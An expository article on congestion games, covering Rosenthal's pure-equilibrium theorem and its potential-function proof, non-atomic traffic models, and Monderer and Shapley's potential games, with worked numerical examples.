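# Congestion games with finitely many players and with a continuum of players: Rosenthal's theorem and its non-atomic counterpart

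## Games about crowded resources, and two ways to count the players

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people competing for shared resources that can become crowded, such as roads or communication links. Each player picks a set of resources, and the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. In 1973 the American economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every such game with finitely many players has an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. Not every game has such an equilibrium. An older model of the same situations treats the players as a continuum, with each player too small to affect anybody's cost. The two models share most of their vocabulary and many of their examples, but they differ on some basic points, starting with the definition of an equilibrium.

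### Strategies, costs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player's cost once all of them have chosen. A strategy is a complete choice, such as a driver's whole route from home to work. A player's cost can depend on everyone's choices, so a driver's journey time depends on the driver's own route and on the routes of all the others. Textbooks more often use payoffs, which players try to raise, than costs, which they try to lower. A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, and costs suit traffic better.

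Because of that dependence, there is usually no single best route, only a best route given what the others do. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no unilateral deviation lowers the cost of the player who makes it. A unilateral deviation is a change of strategy by one player while all the others keep theirs. Equivalently, as Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) put it in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, each player's action is the best one available given the actions of the others.

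Suppose two drivers each choose one of two identical roads, and the delay on each road, in minutes, equals the number of drivers on it. If both take the same road, each is delayed 2 minutes, and either could reduce this to 1 by moving to the empty road, so this is not an equilibrium. If they take different roads, each is delayed 1 minute and would be delayed 2 after moving, so this is an equilibrium. There are two such equilibria, since either driver can be on the left-hand road, and both satisfy the definition equally well. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. The definition only rules out gains from one player moving alone, so a combination of choices can be an equilibrium even if everybody would gain from changing together.

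In this example, each driver picks one road with certainty. Such a choice is called a pure strategy, and an equilibrium in which every player uses a pure strategy is a pure equilibrium. Many games have no pure equilibrium. The standard example is matching pennies, which appears in EconPort's *Nash Equilibrium in Mixed Strategies*. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's coin. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses a penny to the second if they differ.

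| | Second player shows heads | Second player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First player shows heads** | second pays first | first pays second |
| **First player shows tails** | first pays second | second pays first |

If both players show heads, the second loses and would do better with tails. Once the second switches to tails, the first would do better with tails too. The second then wants to switch back to heads, and then so does the first, which returns them to two heads. In each of the four cells, one player loses a penny and could win one instead by turning over their own coin, so no cell is an equilibrium.

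The game does have an equilibrium if players can choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and players then compare expected costs, which are averages weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the second player shows heads with probability q. The first player's expected gain is then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 pennies from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above 1/2, the first player should always show heads. But then the second player should always show tails, which contradicts the assumption about q. A value below 1/2 fails in the same way. The first player's two options yield the same expected gain, zero, only at q = 1/2, and the same reasoning applies with the players exchanged. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player shows heads with probability 1/2. Ohio State University's *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium* notes that a player who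 does this cannot be consistently outwitted.

Allowing lotteries over strategies guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, not just this one. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that any game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Nash defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies that "counters" itself, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the other players' strategies. A pure strategy counts as a mixed strategy that puts all the probability on one option, so the theorem leaves open whether a given game has a pure equilibrium.

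That gap matters in settings such as traffic. A mixed equilibrium is stable only in expectation. Once the lotteries have run, some player may well wish they had chosen differently, and in matching pennies one always does. In a pure equilibrium, each driver takes a definite route and has no reason to switch even after learning which routes the others took.

### Resources, loads and the two-road example

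Congestion games differ from games in general in the form of their costs. Rosenthal (1973) defined these costs for a road network in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*. Each driver picks a path from an origin to a destination. The load on road k, written x_k, is the number of drivers whose paths include it. Each of these drivers incurs a cost of c_k(x_k) on that road, where c_k is the road's cost function, and the total cost of a path is the sum of the costs on its roads. Suppose a path has two roads, the first with a cost of twice its load and the second with a constant cost of 5. If three drivers use the first road, the path has a cost of 6 + 5 = 11 for anyone who takes it, however many drivers use the second road.

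Players may have different origins and destinations, and so different routes to choose from, but players on the same road are interchangeable. Roughgarden (2007) observes in *Routing Games* that the cost to a player depends on the chosen path and the amount of traffic along it, not on who the other travellers are. This rules out a road on which a lorry delays others more than a motorcycle does. It also rules out preferences like those in matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. Rosenthal's theorem implies that no choice of resources could turn matching pennies into a congestion game, because the resulting game would have a pure equilibrium and matching pennies has none.

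The example that recurs throughout this literature has only two roads, and it predates both models. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, traces it to the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) by the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. Pigou described two roads from A to D and supposed that traffic, left alone, would divide until driving a "representative" cart was equally troublesome on both. Moving a few carts from one road to the other could then greatly reduce the trouble on the first while adding only a little on the second. Pigou gave no cost functions and used the carts only to illustrate a claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the example did not support the claim, and Pigou dropped the example from the second edition. According to McDonald,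 it came back in the 1950s, perhaps because a widely used collection of readings reprinted Knight's article in 1952, and transport economists then used it to analyse actual roads.

In the modern, numerical version of the example, two roads lead from the same start to the same destination, and every traveller may take either. One is short and narrow, and its cost to each user equals its load x, the share of all traffic that takes it, from 0 to 1. The other is long and wide, and its cost to each user is 1 whatever its load. If 40 per cent of the traffic takes the narrow road, the cost is 0.4 for each of those travellers and 1 for each of the rest.

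Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, also writes the example for a fixed number of drivers, n. The cost of the narrow road is then the number of drivers on it, and the cost of the wide road is n. With ten drivers, four of them on the narrow road, the costs are 4 and 10. Dividing every cost by n gives 0.4 and 1 again. This doesn't change how any driver ranks the options, so the equilibria stay the same. The two versions therefore describe the same roads but different travellers, so the example has no single solution until one decides how to count the travellers.

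### Whole players or a continuum

With four of the ten drivers on the narrow road, each of the six on the wide road has a cost of 1. If one of those six switched, the load on the narrow road would rise from four to five, and the driver's cost there would be 0.5 rather than the current 0.4. In general, a player who joins a resource with k users raises its load to k + 1, and every user, including the newcomer, then has cost c(k + 1). A game with finitely many players, each of whom changes the load by a definite amount, is called atomic. Rosenthal's games are atomic, and each player adds exactly one unit.

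The alternative is to model the travellers as a continuum, in which no single traveller affects the load. The travellers are the points of a line of length 1, and the size of any group is the length it occupies, so a group that fills two fifths of the line is 40 per cent of the traffic. A single point has no length, so when one traveller changes roads, both loads stay the same. A traveller who switches to a resource with load x therefore faces the cost c(x), the same as those already using it. This is called a non-atomic game. The name comes from measure theory, the mathematics of sizes, in which an atom is an indivisible lump of positive size. A continuum of travellers contains no atoms. Outcomes can often be described without mentioning individual travellers. Roughgarden describes an outcome as a flow, a list of how much traffic takes each route.

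Real roads carry a finite number of drivers. Assuming a continuum is like assuming in economics that a single shopper cannot move the price of bread. It describes people who treat the general level of crowding as given and choose accordingly. On the narrow road, the difference between the two calculations is 0.1 with ten drivers, which a driver might notice, and 0.0001 with ten thousand. One way to arrive at the non-atomic version, which Sakos takes, is to note that costs in this example depend only on the share of players on the narrow road, so the description still makes sense as n grows without limit.

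But the difference can be large for some resources. If a ferry has one place left, the next passenger boards and the one after that waits an hour. Non-atomic models usually exclude such jumps by requiring continuous cost functions. These functions must also have a value at every load, including loads that are not a whole number of drivers, whereas an atomic game with one unit per player uses only the values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. Rosenthal raised this as a difficulty in applying the continuous model to traffic that comes in whole vehicles, since it is unclear what travel time means for a fraction of a driver.

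By then the continuous model was the established one. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the British traffic researcher Wardrop treated traffic as a quantity that can divide in any proportion among alternative routes, and suggested that it would settle where no driver could shorten the journey by changing route. Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten extended the analysis to whole networks in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1956), and showed how to find an equilibrium by minimizing a function. Rosenthal published two papers in 1973. *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers* dealt with roads and cited the 1956 book as an example of the usual approach. *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* stated the result for resources of any kind. In the same year, Schmeidler's *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* extended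 Nash's theorem to games with a continuum of players, using tools that economists had developed for markets with a continuum of traders. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley presented the general theory behind Rosenthal's proof in *Potential Games* (1996).

Each model needs its own proof that an equilibrium exists. For ten drivers, Nash's theorem guarantees one if they can choose their routes at random, and Rosenthal's theorem guarantees one even if they can't. Both theorems assume finitely many players, so a continuum requires a separate argument, with its own assumptions about costs.

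The description of an equilibrium can also be ambiguous. "Half the traffic on each road" could mean that five of the ten drivers take each road, or that every driver tosses a coin each morning, so that all ten occasionally end up on the same road. It could also mean that a haulage firm sends half of its fleet each way. These are different cases in the atomic model, but the non-atomic model represents them all by a single number for the load.

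Another question is how many equilibria a network has, and whether total travel time differs between them. A planner who wants to measure how selfish driving affects a city's total travel time needs to know which equilibrium to use, or that the choice makes no difference. Planners who use the continuous model for a large but finite number of cars also assume that its equilibria are close to those of the finite game. Rosenthal granted that the approximation may be good enough for many practical purposes, but asked in what sense it is good.

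## Rosenthal's model and proof: finitely many whole players

Rosenthal was not yet thirty when his two 1973 papers appeared. Lipman (2018), in *Rosenthal, Robert W. (1944–2002)*, lists his later work on subjects unrelated to traffic, including auctions and sovereign debt. The paper with the general model is three pages long. The network paper explains why one would want a model with whole players when a continuous one was already in use.

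### The trouble with fractions of a driver

In the continuous approach, as Rosenthal set it out, each traveller has one unit of flow to send from an origin to a destination and may divide it among several routes. The variable x_ik is the fraction of traveller i's unit that passes along road k, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. The load x_k is the sum of these fractions over all travellers. At every junction along the way, as much of a traveller's flow must leave as arrives. Subject to these conditions, the modeller looks for the fractions that minimize

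Σ_k ∫ c_k(t) dt, where t runs from 0 to x_k.

For each road, the integral is the area under the cost function's graph from zero to the current load. Rosenthal remarked that the approach resembles models of electrical networks, in which a current can divide between wires in any proportion.

Sometimes the solution consists entirely of whole numbers, so nobody's unit is split, and it is then also an equilibrium for indivisible travellers. With continuous cost functions, no traveller at the minimum could save by moving a small amount of flow to another route, since any such saving would also lower the sum. Moving the whole unit would raise the loads on the new roads, and Rosenthal assumed at this stage that costs never fall as loads rise, so the whole move can't save anything either.

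Often, though, the solution does split travellers, and Rosenthal had two doubts about the continuous model in such cases. The first was how well the solution approximates the traffic when real travellers are indivisible. The network paper gives an example with six travellers in which it badly misstates the traffic on a particular road. The second was what the travel time for a fractional flow means. Suppose a road takes 10 minutes when one driver uses it and 14 minutes when two do. The continuous model also needs a travel time for a load of 1.5, which never occurs, so the modeller has to make one up. That value changes the area under the graph, and so it can change the solution.

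Rosenthal instead treated the problem as a game. Each decision maker controls one indivisible unit and chooses one whole path, taking everyone else's path as given. Finite games may have no equilibrium unless players can randomize, but Rosenthal showed that games of this kind always have one in which no player randomizes.

### The model and its two applications

The general version of the model has four ingredients:

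- a finite number of players, n;
- a finite set of resources, which Rosenthal called "primary factors";
- for each player, a collection of available strategies, each of which is a set of resources;
- for each resource k, a cost function c_k, which assigns a number to each of the loads 1, 2, …, n.

The load x_k is now the number of players whose strategies include resource k. The cost of a strategy is the sum of the costs of its resources, just as the cost of a path is the sum of the costs of its roads.

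Suppose a player currently uses strategy S and considers switching to T. Resources that belong to both strategies keep their loads, because the player is on them before and after. Each resource that belongs to T but not to S gains a user. So a combination of strategies is a pure equilibrium if, for every player and every alternative T,

Σ c_k(x_k) over S ≤ Σ c_k(x_k) over resources in both S and T + Σ c_k(x_k + 1) over resources in T only.

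Sagnol and Borndörfer (2013), in *Lecture #6 Notes Summary*, derive this condition in a slightly more general form. The "+ 1" on the right is the player's own contribution to the crowding.

Each player has their own set of strategies, so the model can represent some differences in taste even though everyone using a given resource incurs the same cost. If one driver particularly dislikes a route, the modeller can add an imaginary resource with a constant cost to that driver's version of the route only.

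Rosenthal applied the model first to road travel and then to firms that share set-up costs, which arise once however many firms benefit. Suppose a pipeline costs 12 million to build and the firms that use it split the bill equally. One user pays 12 million, two pay 6 million each, and three pay 4 million each. The pipeline fits the definition because the cost to each user still depends only on the number of users, although here each additional user lowers the cost to the others.

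### The function and the theorem

To prove that a pure equilibrium exists, Rosenthal adapted the minimization problem from the continuous model. For each resource, add up its costs at every load from one user to the current number of users. Then add the results for all the resources:

Φ = Σ_k [c_k(1) + c_k(2) + … + c_k(x_k)].

An unused resource contributes nothing to the potential. If three drivers use a road whose cost to each driver equals its load, that road contributes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

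The inner sum replaces the integral, and Sagnol and Borndörfer suggest thinking of it as a discrete integral. If bars of width one and heights c_k(1), c_k(2), … stand in a row, the sum is the area of the first x_k bars. Rosenthal noted that the two functions are the same if the cost functions in the continuous model are suitable step functions, which trace the tops of these bars.

Rosenthal's own sum starts at a load of 0, not 1, so it includes an extra term c_k(0) for each resource k. This is the cost of the resource when nobody uses it, so no player ever incurs it. The extra terms add the same constant to Φ whatever the players choose. They therefore don't affect which combination of strategies minimizes Φ, and later authors usually drop them.

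In the network paper, the variables x_ik must equal 0 or 1, whereas the continuous problem allowed any value between them. Rosenthal proved that every game of this type has at least one pure equilibrium and that every solution of the minimization problem is such an equilibrium, so solving that problem is a way to find one.

The modern terms "congestion games" and "potential function" do not come from Rosenthal. The network paper refers instead to "games derived from network equilibrium models" and to an objective function.

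### The proof, step by step

The first step is to show that Φ has a lowest value. There are finitely many players, each with finitely many strategies, so there are finitely many combinations of strategies. Φ therefore takes finitely many values, and one of them is the lowest.

The main step is to work out what happens to Φ when one player switches from strategy S to strategy T while everyone else stays put. Nothing changes on resources that belong to both strategies or to neither, because their loads stay the same. On a resource in S but not in T, the load falls by one. The sum for that resource therefore loses its last term, c_k(x_k), which is exactly what the player was paying there. On a resource in T but not in S, the load rises by one, and the sum gains the term c_k(x_k + 1). That is exactly what the player will pay there after the switch. Altogether,

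change in Φ = Σ c_k(x_k + 1) over resources in T only − Σ c_k(x_k) over resources in S only.

The right-hand side is also the change in the player's own cost, because the costs of resources in both S and T are the same before and after the switch and so cancel.

Take a combination of strategies that minimizes Φ. If some player could lower their cost by switching, the switch would lower Φ by the same amount, which is impossible because Φ is already at its minimum. So the combination is an equilibrium, which proves the theorem.

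We can check this on the two-road example with ten drivers, where each driver's cost is the number of drivers on the narrow road for those who take it, and always 10 on the wide road. With five drivers on each road, the narrow road contributes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 to Φ and the wide road contributes 5 × 10 = 50, for a total of 65. If one driver moves from the wide road to the narrow one, the contributions become 21 and 40, for a total of 61. Φ therefore falls by 4, the same amount as the driver's own cost, which drops from 10 to 6.

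A departing player always removes the last term of the sum, even if that player was the first to choose the road. If the users of a resource arrive one at a time and each is assigned the cost at the moment of arrival, the first is assigned c_k(1), the second c_k(2), and so on. These costs add up to the resource's contribution to Φ. The total is the same in whatever order the players arrive, so we can suppose that the departing player arrived last, and the cost assigned to the last arrival is the current cost.

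This argument relies on each player adding exactly one unit to the load and caring only about the cost of that unit. The second condition matters as much as the first. Rosenthal's network paper ends with a game in which a taxi dispatcher controls two vehicles, and that game has no pure equilibrium.

Roughgarden (2013), in *Algorithmic Game Theory*, describes the players as inadvertently and collectively striving to optimize the potential function Φ. Each player considers only their own cost and need not know that Φ exists, but when one player switches strategy, Φ changes by the same amount as that player's cost. The hard part of the proof is thinking of Φ, and Roughgarden observes that checking it is easy after that.

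### What the proof does not assume

Rosenthal began the network paper by assuming that costs are never negative and never fall as the load rises. After the proof, he notes in parentheses that it used neither assumption. The proof depends only on which terms enter and leave a sum, so it works whatever the values of those terms.

The proof doesn't require cost functions to be continuous either. With n players, a cost function is just a list of n numbers, so continuity places no restriction on it. For example, the proof covers a road that flows freely with up to fifty cars but jams for everyone on it when a fifty-first arrives.

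The proof works even when the costs follow no sensible pattern. Suppose three players can each use a resource or stay out at cost 0, and that the resource costs each user 3 if there is one user, −2 (a benefit) if there are two, and 7 if there are three. Then Φ is 0 with no users, 3 with one, 3 − 2 = 1 with two, and 3 − 2 + 7 = 8 with three. The minimum is at zero users, which is an equilibrium because anyone who entered alone would incur a cost of 3. The game also has equilibria in which exactly two players use the resource, because each of them would lose a benefit of 2 by leaving and the third would incur a cost of 7 by joining.

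Roughgarden adds that the proof never uses the structure of a network, so the resources in a strategy need not form a connected path. The theorem therefore applies to production as well as roads, and to any other setting in which players choose sets of shared resources.

The theorem requires each player's cost to be the sum of the costs of the resources they use, and each resource's cost to depend only on its load. This excludes many games, but the cost values can otherwise be arbitrary.

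### The potential is not the social cost

Since Φ is a sum of costs, it is tempting to read it as the total cost to all the players. The social cost is actually

Σ_k x_k · c_k(x_k),

because each of the x_k users of a resource pays the current cost. For the narrow road with five drivers, this is 5 × 5 = 25, whereas the road contributes only 15 to the potential. Roughgarden illustrates the difference with a graph of the cost function. The contribution to the potential is the area under the curve, and the contribution to the social cost is the whole rectangle that encloses it.

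If players arrive one at a time, the potential is the sum of the costs each player faces on arrival. The social cost is the sum of the costs they face once everyone has arrived. When costs rise with load, the difference is the extra delay that later arrivals impose on earlier ones.

No driver takes that extra delay into account when choosing a road, so the potential and the social cost can move in opposite directions. When the driver in the ten-driver example moves to the narrow road, that driver's travel time and the potential both fall by 4. But the travel time of each of the five drivers already there rises from 5 to 6, a total increase of 5, so the social cost rises from 75 to 76. A combination that minimizes the potential therefore need not minimize the social cost. Rosenthal similarly warned that the continuous model's solution does not generally minimize the sum of travel times.

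The pipeline is a more extreme case, because costs there fall as the load rises. Suppose each of two firms can either share the pipeline or dig its own well for 8 million. Each cell below gives the first firm's cost in millions, followed by the second firm's.

| | Second firm uses the pipeline | Second firm digs a well |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm uses the pipeline** | 6, 6 (Φ = 18) | 12, 8 (Φ = 20) |
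| **First firm digs a well** | 8, 12 (Φ = 20) | 8, 8 (Φ = 16) |

There are two equilibria. If both firms use the pipeline, neither wants to leave, since a well would cost it 8 million instead of 6. If both have wells, neither wants to pay 12 million for a pipeline of its own. Both firms prefer sharing the pipeline, which has a social cost of 12 million rather than 16. Yet the potential is lower with two wells, at 16 rather than 18, because the pipeline contributes 12 + 6 to the potential while the firms pay 6 + 6. Minimizing the potential therefore gives an equilibrium, as Rosenthal's theorem guarantees, but here it is the one that is worse for both firms.

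### Rosenthal's six-resource example

The theorem also leaves open whether there are equilibria that do not minimize the potential. Rosenthal settled this with a network of six roads and two players. Player 1 travels from A to B, taking either road 1 and then road 3, or road 2 and then road 4. Player 2 travels from A to C, taking either road 1 and then road 5, or road 2 and then road 6.

On roads 1 and 2, each user's cost is the square of the load, so it is 1 with one user and 4 with two. Roads 3, 4 and 5 are free. Road 6 always costs 1, so player 2 has a slight reason to prefer road 1. The table shows player 1's cost, player 2's cost and the potential, in that order.

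| | Player 2 takes roads 1 and 5 | Player 2 takes roads 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes roads 1 and 3** | 4, 4 (Φ = 5) | 1, 2 (Φ = 3) |
| **Player 1 takes roads 2 and 4** | 1, 1 (Φ = 2) | 4, 5 (Φ = 6) |

When both players start on road 1, that road contributes 1 + 4 and the other roads contribute nothing, so the potential is 5. When both start on road 2, that road contributes 1 + 4 and road 6 contributes 1, so the potential is 6. When they start on different roads, each of those roads contributes 1, and road 6 contributes another 1 if player 2 uses it. Rosenthal's sum, which starts at a load of 0, is 1 larger in all four cases because road 6 has a cost of 1 even when empty.

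The game has two pure equilibria, and in both the players are on different roads. In the first, player 1 is on road 2 and player 2 is on road 1, each with a cost of 1. Switching alone would raise player 1's cost to 4 and player 2's to 5. In the second, player 1 is on road 1 with a cost of 1, and player 2 is on road 2 with a cost of 2. Switching alone would raise either player's cost to 4. The potential at this second equilibrium is 3, but its minimum is 2, so an equilibrium need not minimize the potential, although every minimizer is an equilibrium.

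If the players swapped starting roads, player 2 would be better off and player 1 would be no worse off. But if they move one at a time, the first to move is made worse off, because joining the other player's road gives the mover a cost of 4. That move raises the potential from 3 to 5 or 6 before the second can lower it to 2.

Rosenthal also compared the two equilibria with the solution of the continuous problem. The combination with a potential of 2 solves that problem too, but the combination with a potential of 3 does not. With one player on each starting road, the cost is 1 on roads 1 and 5 and 2 on roads 2 and 6. If player 2 could divert a tiny fraction of a unit from road 2 to road 1, that fraction would travel at a cost of about 1 instead of 2, so the split would not last. But player 2 can only move as a whole, which would double the load on road 1 and raise the cost there to 4, so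 player 2 stays on road 2.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 starts on road 1 with probability 2/3 and on road 2 with probability 1/3, while player 2 starts on each with probability 1/2. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2, respectively, start on road 1. Player 2's expected cost is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on roads 1 and 5, and 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p on roads 2 and 6. Player 2 is willing to randomize only if these are equal, so p must be 2/3. Player 1's expected cost is 1 + 3q on roads 1 and 3, and 4 − 3q on roads 2 and 4, so q must be 1/2 for the same reason.

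Only player 1 uses unequal probabilities, although player 2 has the extra cost on road 6. Player 1 has to avoid road 2 more than half the time, or player 2 would never be willing to use it. The players choose the same starting road half the time. Their expected costs are 2.5 for player 1 and 3 for player 2, so both do worse than in either pure equilibrium. The expected value of the potential is 4, which is also higher than in either pure equilibrium, so minimizing the potential would never lead to this mixed equilibrium.

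## What a potential function gives, and which finite games have one

Rosenthal's proof works because, when one player switches strategies, the sum Φ changes by the same amount as that player's cost. In *Potential Games*, Monderer and Shapley defined a potential game as any game that has a function with this property, even if the players share no roads or other resources. They could then ask which games have such a function and what follows when one exists.

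### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

An exact potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to every combination of strategies, such that whenever one player switches and the others stay put,

change in the mover's cost = change in Φ.

The same function has to work for every player. Rosenthal's sum does, so every congestion game has an exact potential.

The equality depends on the units in which players count their costs. Suppose one driver counts in minutes, as Φ does, and another in seconds. The second driver's cost then changes by 60 times as much as Φ, although that driver ranks the routes exactly as before. A weighted potential allows for this. Each player i has a fixed positive weight w_i, and

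change in player i's cost = w_i × change in Φ.

The only requirement for an ordinal potential Φ is that it falls exactly when the mover's cost falls. Suppose a driver's cost is the square of the delay. A switch that cuts the delay from 10 minutes to 6 lowers this cost from 100 to 36, which is 16 times the fall in Φ. A switch that cuts the delay from 10 minutes to 9 lowers it from 100 to 81, which is 19 times the fall in Φ. No single weight fits both switches, but both lower the driver's cost and Φ.

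Every exact potential is also a weighted one, with all weights equal to 1, and every weighted potential is also ordinal. With any of them, the pure equilibria are the local minima of Φ, the combinations from which no single player can lower Φ by switching. Rosenthal's six-road game has two such equilibria, with potentials of 2 and 3.

### Why improvement paths end

An improvement path is a sequence of single-player moves, each of which lowers the mover's cost. In a finite game with a potential Φ, every improvement path is finite. Φ falls at every move, so no combination of strategies can recur, and there are only finitely many combinations. Monderer and Shapley named this the finite improvement property. Players who keep making such moves therefore reach a pure equilibrium, where nobody can lower their cost by moving alone.

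Rosenthal's theorem establishes that an equilibrium exists. The property also guarantees that the players reach one from any starting point and in any order of moves, even if they sometimes make an improving switch that is not their best.

*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives an example in which three drivers travel from S to T through X, through Y, or through X and then Y. The table shows the cost of each road to each driver who uses it.

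| Road | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose driver A goes through X and then Y, driver B through X only, and driver C through Y only. Their costs are 9, 5 and 9, and Φ is 18. If C switches to the route through X, C's cost falls to 8 and Φ falls to 17. A's cost is now 7, and A can reduce it to 5 by going through Y only, which lowers Φ to 15. B and C then each have a cost of 6, and nobody can gain by moving, so the path has reached an equilibrium in two moves. If A had moved first, from the long route to the one through X, one move would have been enough.

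The players must move one at a time. If two drivers share one of two identical roads and both switch at once, they end up sharing the other road, and they can repeat this indefinitely.

Monderer and Shapley also showed that a finite game has the finite improvement property exactly when it has a function that falls whenever a mover's cost falls. The function may also fall when the mover's cost doesn't change. In a game with the property, one such function gives each combination the length of the longest improvement path that starts there. After an improving move, the longest path from the new combination is at least one step shorter, so the function falls. Matching pennies has no potential of any kind, because its players can keep making improving moves around the four cells forever.

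### A test with four moves

An exact potential is unique up to an additive constant. Suppose Φ and Ψ are both exact potentials of the same game. When one player changes strategy, Φ and Ψ both change by the change in that player's cost, so Φ − Ψ stays the same. The players can get from any combination of strategies to any other by changing strategies one at a time, so Φ − Ψ is the same for every combination.

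The same idea lets us calculate the potential. We set it to 0 at some combination and find its value at any other by adding up the movers' changes in cost along a route there. This works only if all routes to the same combination give the same total, or equivalently, if the total is zero along any route that returns to its start.

Monderer and Shapley proved that checking cycles of four moves is enough to determine whether a game has an exact potential. In each cycle, one player switches strategy, a second player switches, the first switches back and then the second switches back, while everyone else stays put. If the moving players' payoff changes sum to zero around every such cycle, then the order in which two players switch doesn't affect the sum of their payoff changes.

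To see why this is enough, fix a combination a, and let Φ(b) be the total change in the movers' costs when the players switch one at a time from their strategies in a to their strategies in b. Swapping two consecutive moves doesn't change this total, so the order of moves doesn't matter. Now let b′ differ from b only in player i's strategy, and let player i move last in going from a to b and from a to b′. The two sequences differ only in that last move, so Φ(b′) − Φ(b) equals player i's cost at b′ minus player i's cost at b.

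Matching pennies fails the test. Each of the four moves around the cycle turns the mover's loss of one penny into a gain of one, an improvement of 2, so the total is 8 rather than 0. The prisoner's dilemma passes, at least with the numbers that Monderer and Shapley used. Each of two players can defect or cooperate. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The numbers are payoffs, which players want to raise, so Φ rises when the mover gains.

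| | Second player defects | Second player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **First player defects** | 1, 1 (Φ = 4) | 9, 0 (Φ = 3) |
| **First player cooperates** | 0, 9 (Φ = 3) | 6, 6 (Φ = 0) |

Both players start by defecting. If the first player switches to cooperation, their payoff falls from 1 to 0. If the second player then switches too, their payoff falls from 9 to 6. When they return to defection in the same order, the first player's payoff rises by 3 and then the second player's rises by 1. The four changes sum to zero, so the game has an exact potential.

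### Congestion games in disguise

Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. This means we can invent resources and assign a set of them to each strategy so that all players receive exactly their original payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, is a congestion game in this sense, although it involves no roads or other shared resources.

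Each player's payoff is the sum of the potential Φ, which is the same for everybody, and a remainder. When a player switches strategies, their payoff and Φ change by the same amount, so the remainder depends only on what the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the remainder is −3 for a player whose opponent defects and 6 for a player whose opponent cooperates.

*Congestion models and weighted Bayesian potential games* describes a potential game as the sum of a coordination game, in which all players receive the same payoff, and a dummy game, in which a player's payoff doesn't depend on their own choice. In *Congestion Games and Potentials Reconsidered*, Voorneveld, Borm and colleagues give an easier proof than the original of the equivalence between potential games and congestion games.

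Each part needs its own set of resources. The common part has one resource for each combination of strategies. A player uses that resource when choosing the strategy that the combination assigns to that player. The resource gives each user a payoff equal to the value of Φ at that combination, but only if all players use it. The resource for the combination the players choose is the only one of these that they all use.

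For the remainders, we use one resource for each player and each combination of choices the others could make. That player always uses the resource, and each of the others uses it only when departing from their choice in the combination. A lone user receives the player's remainder for that combination, while two or more users receive nothing. The player is therefore alone on the resource exactly when all the others make the choices in the combination.

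The prisoner's dilemma has four combinations of choices, and each of its two players faces two possible choices by the other, so the construction uses 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 resources. In the names below, D stands for defecting and C for cooperating.

| Resource | First player uses it when | Second player uses it when | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | defecting | defecting | 4 to each if both use it |
| DC | defecting | cooperating | 3 to each if both use it |
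| CD | cooperating | defecting | 3 to each if both use it |
| CC | cooperating | cooperating | 0 |
| First against D | always | cooperating | −3 to a lone user |
| First against C | always | defecting | 6 to a lone user |
| Second against D | cooperating | always | −3 to a lone user |
| Second against C | defecting | always | 6 to a lone user |

Suppose the first player defects and the second cooperates. Both use DC, which gives them 3 each. The first player is alone on "First against C" and receives 6, for a total of 9. The second player is alone on "Second against D" and receives −3, for a total of 0. These totals match the original payoffs, as do the totals for the other three combinations.

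A resource that gives a payoff only when everybody uses it doesn't look much like a road, which gets worse as more people use it. But we can add any constant to Φ, and a suitable choice makes every resource behave like a road. Here, we subtract 4 from Φ everywhere and add 4 to every remainder. A second user then lowers the payoff from each kind of resource: DC gives 0 to a lone user and −1 to each of two, while "First against C" gives 10 to a lone user and 0 to each of two. The same adjustment works in any finite game with an exact potential, if the constant is large enough. So requiring that costs never fall as loads rise would not shrink Rosenthal's class in this sense.

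The construction proves that an equivalent congestion game exists, but it isn't a compact way to describe a game. With ten players and two strategies each, it needs 1,024 resources for the common part and 5,120 for the remainders.

### How broad the class is

Rosenthal's class is the set of finite games with an exact potential. Games outside it can still have an ordinal potential. The four-move test requires an exact equality between payoffs, which a small change can break. If the first player's payoff of 9 in the prisoner's dilemma became 9.5, the changes around the cycle would sum to 0.5, and the game would have no exact potential. Yet both players would still prefer to defect, and the old Φ would still be an ordinal potential.

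Fabrikant and colleagues call the equivalence disappointing, since it means that the method proves essentially nothing beyond Rosenthal's theorem as long as the potential must change by exactly as much as the mover's payoff. They illustrate what a looser definition adds with a game about political parties. Each person joins one of two parties, and each pair of people has a weight, which is positive for friends and negative for enemies. A person's payoff is 1 if their weights with members of their own party add up to more than their weights with members of the other party, and −1 if they add up to less. The total weight of all pairs who share a party, minus the total weight of all pairs who don't, rises whenever someone with payoff −1 changes party, so improvement paths end. This difference isn't an exact potential, because it can rise by any positive amount, while the mover's payoff always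 rises by 2.

*Representation of finite games as network congestion games* shows that every finite game is a congestion game on a network if players are allowed to have different weights, or if they have equal weights but are allowed different cost functions. Both classes therefore include games with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies.

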